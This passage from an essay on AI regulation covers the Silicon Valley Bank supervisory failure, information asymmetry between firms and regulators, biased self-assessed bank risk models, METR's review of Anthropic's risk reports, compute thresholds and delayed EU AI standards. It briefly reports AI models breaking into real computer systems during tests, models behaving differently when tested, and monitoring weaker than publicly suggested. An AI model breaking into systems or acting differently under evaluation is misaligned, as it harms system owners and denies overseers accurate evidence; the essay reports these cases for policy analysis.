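Supervisors had warnings, so why they delayed matters most. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. No written policy required this; staff inferred it from meetings and their superiors' behaviour. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

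Good profits made the warnings easier to discount. The bank's weak controls had not yet lost it money, and supervisors treated this as offsetting the weaknesses. They also gave the bank credit for effort when it had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. They could have cited a violation, but held back because the bank was looking for a suitable person.

Fear of starting a panic affected at least one decision. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. ABA Banking Journal (2023), citing the Federal Reserve's inspector general, reports that senior officials considered removing him after discussing the downgrade. They left him in place partly because the market might have taken his removal as a sign that the bank was in decline.

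A shortage of staff also played a part. Supervisory hours fell between 2017 and 2019 while the bank grew, and the new team had 15 people at the end of 2022 instead of the 20 it requested. The approval rule also helps explain the delay. An examiner who pressed for a downgrade risked an immediate dispute with the bank and her superiors, while the bank's failure seemed remote.

The review has its own weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote it in under seven weeks and with hindsight. They had not supervised the bank, but they worked for the Federal Reserve. Michael Barr, who ordered the review, had been in charge of supervision only since July 2022, so an explanation that stressed his predecessor's policies suited him. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) separately confirmed that officials had identified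 weaknesses at the bank but did not downgrade it until August 2022.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, ordered another review from an outside firm, Starling. Its first instalment, in September 2026, reassessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). By Bowman's account, the review has so far found that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that responsibility was split between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. It did not blame the 2018 law in which Congress told the Federal Reserve to fit its rules to a bank's size and risk (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*).

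Two Democratic senators had demanded in June that Bowman cancel the review. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they pointed out that Randal Quarles, who designed the looser rules of 2019, had chaired another Starling report, and that Bowman had voted for those rules. Each review thus reached conclusions that suited the official who ordered it. The two conflict less than the politics suggests, because the 2023 review also blamed Federal Reserve choices that went beyond what Congress required. Both found that supervisors saw serious problems and did not make the bank fix them in time.

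### What the Federal Reserve has changed

Bowman has since rewritten the instructions to examiners. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells them to issue a binding finding on a bank's safety only if a problem has caused significant harm to the bank's finances or creates a significant probability of it. Enforcement action over unsafe practices requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. If a bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will usually make only a non-binding observation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the principles on balance favour the banks.

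Parts of the new approach would probably have made it harder to act against Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's earliest clear failings were in management and controls, which examiners may no longer weight more heavily than other parts of a bank's rating. Reviews that compare several large banks now need special permission, and one such review had begun to expose the flaws in Silicon Valley Bank's withdrawal tests when the bank failed. Other parts of the approach would have helped. Examiners must report significant threats early, and they may count a loss as significant if it leaves a bank short of capital when its assets are valued at market prices. Silicon Valley Bank was in deep trouble by that measure during 2022.

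Bowman said in the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025) that the aim was to sharpen supervision rather than narrow it. Barr, still a governor, warned against narrowing it, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025). Bowman is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each under a single leader, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. Clearer responsibility could speed up decisions, since an official who cannot share the blame for waiting has more reason to act. But examiners also need to believe that their superiors will support them. The memo invites banks to report staff who depart from the principles. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* describes reports that Bowman pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained,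 and senators have asked her about them. If the reports are true, other examiners will have noticed and may expect less support from their superiors.

### Which way an AI regulator would lean

An AI regulator might become as cautious as the FDA after thalidomide. If a model helped someone carry out a deadly attack, investigators could identify the official who had judged it safe. The benefits of releasing it three months earlier would be spread thinly over many users, most of whom could have managed with the previous model. A general-purpose model can also go wrong in far more ways than a drug, and the official who approved it might be blamed for any of them.

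The first reason to expect forbearance is that most AI regulators do not have to approve models. Where the law requires no licence, a model stays on the market unless an official intervenes, just as a bank stays open unless its regulator closes it. If she orders the model's withdrawal, millions of users and the companies that build on it will notice the same day. Governments also see AI as a contest with other countries, so a president or minister may accuse her of helping a foreign rival. The harm she fears may never happen while she is in office. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, an official who serves for three years has about a 6% chance of seeing one, although the chance over 30 years is about 45%.

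The bodies that exist now seem to have a stronger incentive to forbear than to intervene. They can still intervene, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and one disaster could quickly reverse the incentive, as thalidomide did for drugs. The design of the rule matters as much as the official's character. A timid official who has to sign a licence will tend to delay it, while the same official in charge of products already on sale will tend to leave them there. If licences took effect automatically after a deadline, officials would be back in Kelsey's position, where stopping a product took repeated effort.

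Very severe harms create a further difficulty, because an official risks losing the same job whether her mistake kills ten people or ten million. Suppose that wrongly approving a model would do 1,000 times as much damage as wrongly refusing it. Approval is then justified only if the probability that the model is safe exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. But an official who personally fears wrongful approval four times as much as wrongful refusal will approve at any probability above 80%. She would be far too lenient with this model, even though the same threshold would look overcautious at an agency that handled ordinary products.

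## What firms know and regulators do not

An official who fears both kinds of error in the right proportion still needs evidence about the product, and the firm holds most of it. A developer has usually tested its model more than anyone else has, and it knows which results it left out of its report. Economists use the term information asymmetry for cases like this, where the firm knows something relevant about its product or its own conduct that the regulator does not.

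A hidden type is a fact about the product that the regulator cannot see, such as how dangerous it is. A developer's private tests might show that its new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. A hidden action is something the firm does or fails to do without the regulator seeing. The developer might promise six weeks of safety testing, stop after two because a competitor is about to release a model, and file a report that looks much like one based on the full six weeks. A regulator has to uncover the fact to deal with a hidden type, but dealing with a hidden action requires changing the firm's behaviour, for example by making the developer pay for accidents that more care would have prevented.

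### Terms that make a firm reveal itself

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out in the 1980s how a regulator might handle both problems together. In their model, a regulator pays a firm, such as an electricity company, to provide a service. Some firms are naturally cheaper to run than others, and managers can choose how hard they work to cut costs. The regulator sees only the accounts, so it can't tell whether a firm's costs are high because it is naturally expensive to run or because its managers made little effort.

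If the regulator pays a fixed price, managers work hard to cut costs because they keep every dollar they save. But the price has to be high enough for a high-cost firm to survive, so a low-cost firm makes a large profit. Reimbursing all costs removes that profit but also any reason to save. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator offers a menu of terms and lets the firm choose. A low-cost firm takes the fixed price because it expects to spend less than that, and a high-cost firm takes a deal that repays most of its costs. The regulator can therefore infer from the choice whether the firm's costs are high or low, which it could not observe directly.

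The regulator has to pay for this information. A low-cost firm could take the cost-sharing deal, make less effort and let its costs rise to the level of a high-cost firm's. To prevent this, the regulator must set the fixed price high enough to leave the low-cost firm a profit that is at least as attractive, which economists call an information rent. The regulator can reduce the rent by demanding less effort under the cost-sharing deal, since a low-cost firm then gains less by pretending to have high costs. But a firm whose costs really are high will then waste more money.

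An AI regulator could offer a similar menu. Suppose three more months of testing would cost any developer $50 million, and a serious accident would do $1 billion of damage. Developers may do the extra testing and owe nothing for accidents, or release immediately and pay for all the damage. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 1% expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it releases immediately. One that puts the chance at 20% expects to pay $200 million, so it chooses the tests. The menu works only if developers know their own risk and could pay the $1 billion.

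In a 1991 paper, Laffont and Tirole modeled a supervisor between Congress and a firm who sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low. If she reports it, Congress lowers the price and the firm loses its rent. If that rent is $40 million, the firm would pay up to that much for her silence, perhaps through a well-paid job later rather than cash. She can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so Congress cannot distinguish a supervisor who colludes with the firm from an honest one who found nothing.

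Congress can reward a regulator for producing evidence, but the reward has to match what the firm could offer her to hide it. Congress can also offer the firm terms that depend less on what she finds, which gives them less reason to collude. A cruder rule can therefore be better than a finely adjusted one if Congress doubts that the agency's officials will report honestly. That doubt is reasonable in AI, where a test result that delays a major release could cost a developer far more than an official earns in a lifetime.

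### When a bad product is worth submitting

A test can also separate good products from bad ones before anyone takes it, because a firm that expects to fail may not apply. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, model a drug company that knows whether its product works and a regulator that does not. A worthless product passes by luck with probability a, testing costs C and approval is worth R. The company's expected profit from submitting a worthless product is aR − C, so it applies when

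aR > C.

Suppose a company's chance of approval, a, is 0.05, approval is worth $1 billion and testing costs $20 million. The expected value of applying is $50 million before testing costs, so the company applies even though it will fail 19 times out of 20.

Bates and colleagues give the example of a $10 million trial that worthless drugs pass 5% of the time and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a worthless drug would lose $5 million on average by applying, so it stays away and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average, so it applies. With 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will then be worthless. The test is the same in both cases, so a regulator can't judge how reliable its approvals are from the test's error rate alone. It also has to know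 what approval is worth to the applicants.

The regulator could add a penalty for firms whose approved products turn out to be worthless. Suppose it catches half of them. With a penalty F, the expected profit becomes a(R − F/2) − C. In the $20 million example, and counting in millions, this reaches zero when

0.05(1,000 − F/2) = 20,

which gives a penalty of $1.2 billion. That is more than the approval was worth, and many firms could not pay it. Under the AI Act's 3% cap, only a company with annual revenue of about $40 billion could face such a fine, and California's penalties are far smaller. Better detection reduces the penalty needed, to about $670 million if the regulator catches 90% of failures, and this is one reason to require firms to report incidents.

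Without a penalty, the test deters bad applicants only if a, the chance that a bad product passes, is below C/R, the cost of the test divided by what the product would earn. If a developer spends $5 million on required safety tests for a model that will earn $10 billion, the tests must pass a dangerous model less than once in 2,000 attempts. Nobody yet knows how to build a safety test that reliable. Firms can also repeat a cheap test. After 14 independent attempts at a test with a = 0.05, a bad product will more likely than not have passed at least once. A high application fee would discourage repeated attempts, but it would also discourage small developers with good products.

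Bates and colleagues applied the calculation to the FDA, assuming trial costs of $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts, and a company that submitted one would lose money on average even if approval were worth $10 billion. If the agency accepts one success out of two, the placebo passes almost 5% of the time, and the same company would gain $444 million on average. They give aducanumab as a real example of such weak evidence. Few companies would knowingly test a placebo, but many have to decide whether to test a drug they doubt, and a looser standard makes testing it more attractive.

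Their solution is to let a company's permitted earnings rise with the strength of its evidence, so that a worthless product earns no more on average than its trial cost. If testing costs $20 million, a licence to earn $1 billion requires a result that a worthless product would produce at most 2% of the time. For a licence to earn $200 million, the limit would be 10%. They prove that a regulator who has no idea how many applicants are bad can do no better in the worst case. An AI regulator might achieve something similar by limiting how many people can use a model until the evidence improves.

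The model leaves out hidden actions that affect the test result. A developer can train its AI system on questions like those in the test, which makes a dangerous system more likely to pass without making it any safer.

### Two failing models that pass together

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to AI companies in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They want a rule under which providers lose money by entering the market if they break the requirements and make a profit if they meet them. The regulator cannot look inside the model and sees only how the service performs on a sample of cases. The paper proves that, apart from a technical condition, such a rule exists only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing.

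Many checklists do not meet this condition. Suppose a law requires software that assesses loan applications to make errors on fewer than 10% of men and fewer than 10% of women. Model A makes errors on 4% of men and 14% of women, and Model B makes errors on 14% of men and 4% of women, so both fail. A provider that sends each application to A or B at random, with equal probability, will make errors on 9% of each group on average and pass without improving either model.

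More careful licence terms can't solve this. The expected value of any licence to the mixed service is the average of its expected values to A and to B. If the terms make A and B unprofitable, they also make the mixed service unprofitable, even though it complies with the law. If they make the mixed service profitable, at least one of the failing models would be profitable on its own. So however honest and well staffed the agency is, it will either license a provider whose model fails or exclude one that complies.

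A regulator could treat such mixtures as failing and accept the loss of some compliant providers. It could also set a single limit on the average error across all applicants. Mixing two models that exceed this limit can't produce one that meets it. But if half the applicants are women, Model A would pass despite its 14% error rate for women. Singh and colleagues give legislators a way to check, before passing a law, whether incentives can enforce its requirements. The check assumes that providers know how their own models perform and stay out of the market when they expect to lose money.

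### Banks that calculated their own risk

In these models the evidence is noisy, but the firm does not produce it. Firms often do measure their own risk, as large banks do for their loans. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The older international rules required the same share of capital for nearly all loans to companies. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own statistical model, if supervisors had approved it, to estimate each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

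Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using the German central bank's records of individual loans. Banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rule. The same company could also have loans of both kinds from different banks. The researchers could therefore compare the two kinds of loans without just comparing good banks with bad ones, or safe borrowers with risky ones.

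When a bank's default estimates determined its capital requirements, the estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a model predicted 10 defaults in 1,000 loans, about 15 to 20 borrowers would default. The models did not understate defaults this way for loans still under the standard rule, where a low estimate saved no capital. Banks with more to gain from low estimates understated defaults by more. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often but carried lower capital requirements. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk missing from the regulatory estimates.

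A financial crisis during these years could make any forecast look optimistic, but it would have affected loans under both systems. In a separate study of American loans that several banks had made jointly, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that banks with less capital reported a lower default risk for the same borrower. Both results fit Goodhart's law, which Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) discuss in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* and which says that a statistical measure tends to stop working once authorities use it for control. In 2017 international regulators limited how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The models can't reduce the bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of the standard figure. In Laffont and Tirole's model, cruder rules like this one are preferable when supervision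 is unreliable.

AI developers are in a similar position when they evaluate their own models. They design many of the tests, run them, and decide how to describe the results, and a finding of low risk can let them release sooner or with fewer safeguards. Supervisors in Germany had approved the banks' models and still got biased numbers. Researchers could detect the bias by comparing predictions with outcomes, because the banks' forecasts covered thousands of loans, some of which default every year. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. A developer that estimated a risk at one in 10,000 when it was really one in 100 would probably go years without a catastrophe that revealed the error. AI developers do not yet have a formula like the banks', though, in which each small reduction in estimated risk saves a known amount of money.

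### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some developers let outsiders check their evaluations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. The August 2026 report is the most informative case for regulators because METR read a version that the public could not.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It argued that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

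Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter their conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

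The withheld material affected their view of the safeguards because it included examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have reached the same verdict of low risk while relying too much on the monitoring. This difference will matter more as models improve, because it will no longer be possible to argue that they lack the ability to cause the harm, and the safeguards will have to prevent it.

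METR's reviewers also depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write, because they did not have the underlying records. METR's access has varied from one review to the next. For an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In a separate review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. The error does not prove bias, but nobody could have found it from the published summary. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

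In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR much wider access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. They will learn more this way, but they may also come to share their hosts' outlook, as some bank examiners did.

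Evaluators gained wider access to company information, but the public did not. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on the same subject. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.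 The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but did not disclose how close that estimate was to two.

Outside scrutiny can also uncover things the firm did not know. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. While collecting records to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

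### Why firms sometimes volunteer bad news

Some economists would reply that regulators do not always need to force firms to disclose information, because customers can draw conclusions from a firm's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose five developers have models that give dangerous answers to 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of test questions, and each can prove its own figure. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, 3%, so the developers at 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Customers then assume 4% for those still silent, so the developer at 3% publishes, and then the one at 4%. Only the developer at 5% stays silent, and customers can infer that its model is the worst.

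Developers disclose a good deal voluntarily. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August document, lists embarrassing episodes that the company described there, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and leaving unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company may hope that such candour will make its reassurances more credible.

But in real markets the process often stops before every firm discloses. Alan Mathios found that before American law required nutrition labels, all the low-fat salad dressings he studied had them, while most of the fattier dressings did not. Once labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so some buyers had evidently not inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat.

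The argument also requires claims that outsiders can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. If a developer with a safe model can't prove its safety figure, publishing it brings little advantage, because a competitor can simply assert the same figure.

Readers also cannot assume that each gap in a company's disclosures hides bad news. Anthropic says it redacted details because they would help other developers move faster, and that could be entirely true. A company may also have nothing to disclose because it has not run a test. If customers can't distinguish it from a company that ran the test and disliked the result, the second company can conceal that result by staying silent, and both have a reason to avoid tests that might go badly. A duty to publish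 results does not help with this unless the law also requires the tests.

Finally, customers reward information about risks to themselves. A business that buys access to a model wants to know whether the model will leak company data or make accounting mistakes. The risk that the model will help a stranger build a weapon falls almost entirely on other people, so a developer gains few sales by proving its model safe in that respect and loses few by saying nothing.

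## What nobody yet knows how to measure

Suppose a developer gave its regulator everything it has: the model, the training data, every test record and every internal message. This would end the information asymmetry between them, so the regulator could check whether the company did the six weeks of safety testing it promised. Technical uncertainty would remain, because neither the regulator nor the developer would know how likely the model is to help someone carry out a mass poisoning in the next year.

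The power to demand records can't answer a question that needs research, so it matters which kind of question an agency faces. Many real questions need both records and research. The underlying records would probably have settled some of METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report, but not all.

An agency must carry out its mandate even when technical questions are unsettled. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) argue that agencies are better placed than legislatures to find the limits of what is known, and that a central part of their work is to discover things Congress didn't realize it needed to know.

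### Where the measurements fail

Fairness has too many measures, and Guha and colleagues note that its technical definitions often conflict. For example, suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, which 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would do well. If a program picks 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the others in each group, its error rates are the same for both. But 40 of the 50 people it selects from group A are good, compared with 16 of the 32 it selects from group B.

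The program is fair if judged by its error rates but not if judged by its selection rates, since group B's rate is only 64% of group A's. Its picks are also correct about 80% of the time for group A but only half the time for group B. People who have seen all the data can still disagree about whether the program is fair, and further research would not settle the question. Somebody has to choose which measure to use, as New York City did when it told auditors to compare selection rates.

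Dangerous capability is different, because there is a fact to find out but no safe way to observe it directly. Testers use substitutes, such as exam questions on chemistry, then guess how much a model that scores well would help an untrained person with poor equipment make a poison. Even ordinary tests are often weak. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it.

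Testers need very large samples to measure rare failures. If a model gives no dangerous answer in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Models sometimes behave differently when they are being tested, so their test results may not predict how they behave in real use.

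That resemblance is hard to achieve for a general-purpose model, because it has no fixed set of uses for testers to sample. The same model may draft letters, write software and run a company's purchasing. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that risks increasingly come from several models working together, where one model's error can spread to the rest, but current laws attach duties to individual models. Developers also keep changing their products, so a careful study that takes a year may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

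### Counting computation instead

An agency that can't measure its goal may instead measure something it hopes will correlate with it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and training it on 17 trillion would put it just over.

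De Mooy explains that a threshold based on computation is appealing because computation is measurable, developers know it before training starts, and it depends on expensive hardware that is hard to hide. But she calls it a screen, not a definition of risk. A developer can plan a training run to stay below the threshold, and can add abilities afterwards through further training that takes little computation.

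Better algorithms can make the compute threshold outdated within a few years. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer that needed 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 needs 10²⁵ in 2026 and half that in 2027, when a model with the same ability no longer falls under the presumption. Cheaper hardware also lets more companies exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable, so the agency's list can grow longer while missing more of the models that matter.

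Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Either decision requires officials to judge what the model can do, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. The threshold is still useful for deciding which developers to look at first. American export controls have long worked this way, with published limits on encryption strength or processor speed while the government's own tests stayed secret. De Mooy wants a similar public screen for AI, backed by tests of dangerous abilities and updated by a designated authority.

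### Standards from a committee

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be accurate, and requires their providers to manage risks and deal with bias. It leaves the technical detail, including how to measure these things, to standards written by private bodies, as EU product law has done since 1985. The Commission reviews each standard, and if it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a firm which follows the standard complies with the law.

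A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, was responsible for the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of this committee in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of this 55% represented American companies, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. In its questions to the European Commission (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory put academia's share at 16% and civil society's at 9%.

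Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and a count of seats doesn't show who won the arguments. Companies also employ the engineers and can pay them to attend meetings for years. CEN and CENELEC (2025) reply that no European work on AI standards has ever drawn wider participation. It is more troubling that the Commission could find out so little about the people whose text would carry legal weight. It told the campaigners that the department in charge held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission wrote to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, that seven of its officials were registered as observers and advisers. They could point out conflicts with the law but took no part in the drafting. The Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures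 transparency and accountability*, 2026).

The committee was also slow. The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. In October 2025 the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures. They had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and they agreed to skip the final vote on any standard whose public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version.

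The first finished standard came out in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. A company can follow such a framework without anyone having decided how much bias is too much. The draft on bias was much further behind. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), it was due to go to public consultation only in September, along with the draft on data quality. Difficulty with measurement could explain this order, but so could ordinary committee delays.

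### Postponing the rules

In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two main reasons: the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. The delay was therefore due to a shortage of capacity as well as to missing measures.

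Supporters of the delay argued that firms would otherwise spend heavily on guessing what the law required, and that authorities in different countries would guess differently. Critics included the EU's data protection authorities, which warned in a joint opinion in January 2026 that delay could weaken fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

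The amended law gives the critics another argument. A provider that puts a type of system on the market before the rules start can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Each month of delay adds more exempt systems, although frequent updates should bring many of them under the rules.

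The prospect of delay also affects the incentives of the people who write the standards. The European Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support, with a latest possible date. A company that disliked the rules and had staff on the standards committee would have had a reason to let the work drag on until that date. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which removes this incentive unless companies expect another postponement.

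The value of delaying a rule depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a rule costs $60 million a year and relies on a test that has an even chance of being valid. The rule prevents $100 million of harm a year if the test is valid and none if it is not. Imposing it permanently loses $10 million a year on average. If the agency waits until researchers have checked the test and then imposes the rule only if the test is valid, the average gain from then on is $20 million a year. If nobody does the research, waiting gains nothing. If the only way to check the test is to use it on real products, the agency should impose the rule for a trial period, accept an expected loss of $10 million a year during the trial, and drop the rule if the test proves invalid. Hurwitz and Manne argue more generally that regulation should include ways to produce the information it lacks.

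### McCarty's model of a complex industry

An agency that adopts an industry's measures will often end up with policies close to what the industry wants. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) shows that this can happen without bad faith. In its model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants.

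For example, suppose a regulator wants safety tests to last three weeks longer than developers do. It can accept the developers' practice or set a length itself. If the loss is the square of the error in weeks, accepting their practice gives a loss of 9. On an easy subject, the regulator's own number is typically off by two weeks, a loss of 4, so it overrules the developers. On a hard subject, its number is typically off by four weeks, a loss of 16, so it does better to accept their practice. The regulator is equally honest and wants the same thing in both cases.

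Critics who saw only the second decision would probably suspect capture, but Moss and Carpenter point out in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that on some complex subjects such a result may be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. Weber (2012), in *Structural Reform as Anitidote to Complexity Capture*, still calls the problem "capture". The distinction matters a great deal in practice, because a ban on later jobs in industry would not change the decisions of McCarty's regulator, whereas independent expertise would.

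McCarty also found that a firm invests less in regulating itself when its goals differ from the agency's, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, reach a similar conclusion about banks that build risk models and choose which of them to show a regulator. Monitoring uncovers the hidden models but leads the bank to produce less information. They find that heavy monitoring is worthwhile when the bank gains either a great deal from information or very little. A bank that gains a great deal will presumably do most of the work anyway, and one that gains very little has little work to discourage.

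The model's central assumption is that the agency has no expertise of its own, which is only partly true of AI. Academics study released models and publish what they find, independent evaluators and government institutes run their own tests, and the EU's AI Office has some technical staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the European Commission and its research centre reviewed all the draft AI standards, and the Commission took this as confirmation that it could judge the final versions without outside consultants. But those officials were reviewing texts, and checking a company's claims about an unreleased model requires access that outsiders get mostly by agreement with the company. McCarty's result should therefore hold more strongly for a developer's internal safeguards than for bias in hiring software, which researchers can study from outside if they can get the data.

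McCarty also treats the industry as one firm, while AI developers disagree in public about regulation and can contradict each other's evidence, which should help an agency. But the firm in his model understands its own business, so a regulator that defers to it at least gets good information in return. AI developers, like regulators, are guessing about the likelihood of a catastrophe, so an agency that adopts their measure may take on their bias and learn very little.

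### How drug regulators got their measures

Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as a case where regulation produces information that overcomes the difficulty McCarty describes. Companies know their drugs best, but the FDA makes them produce evidence by a method they do not control, a system that took decades to develop.

From 1938 to 1962, American companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and doctors judged whether it worked mostly from experience. In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that assigned patients at random. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on the drug had died, against 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. Random assignment kept doctors from favouring the drug by giving it to the patients most likely to recover.

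The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but the FDA did not define these in regulations until 1970, 22 years after the streptomycin trial. The agency also had outside experts review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had classed 1,051 of about 3,400 products as ineffective, so for decades patients had been taking many drugs that did not do what their makers claimed.

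Agreeing on what to count took longer still. Deaths are easy to count but slow to accumulate, so trials often use a substitute such as blood pressure. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such heartbeats lead to sudden death. A large trial then found that 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so anyone who measured only those would have called the treatment a success.

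AI regulators can copy part of the method of drug trials. Researchers can randomly give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compare how well they carry out a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. This measures how much the model helps people more directly than an exam of the model does. But evidence about a pill accumulates over decades because its chemistry stays the same, while a developer may replace its model before the novices have finished. No trial can use a catastrophe, the outcome that worries legislators most, as its endpoint.

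## Disclosure rules and what agencies do with the reports

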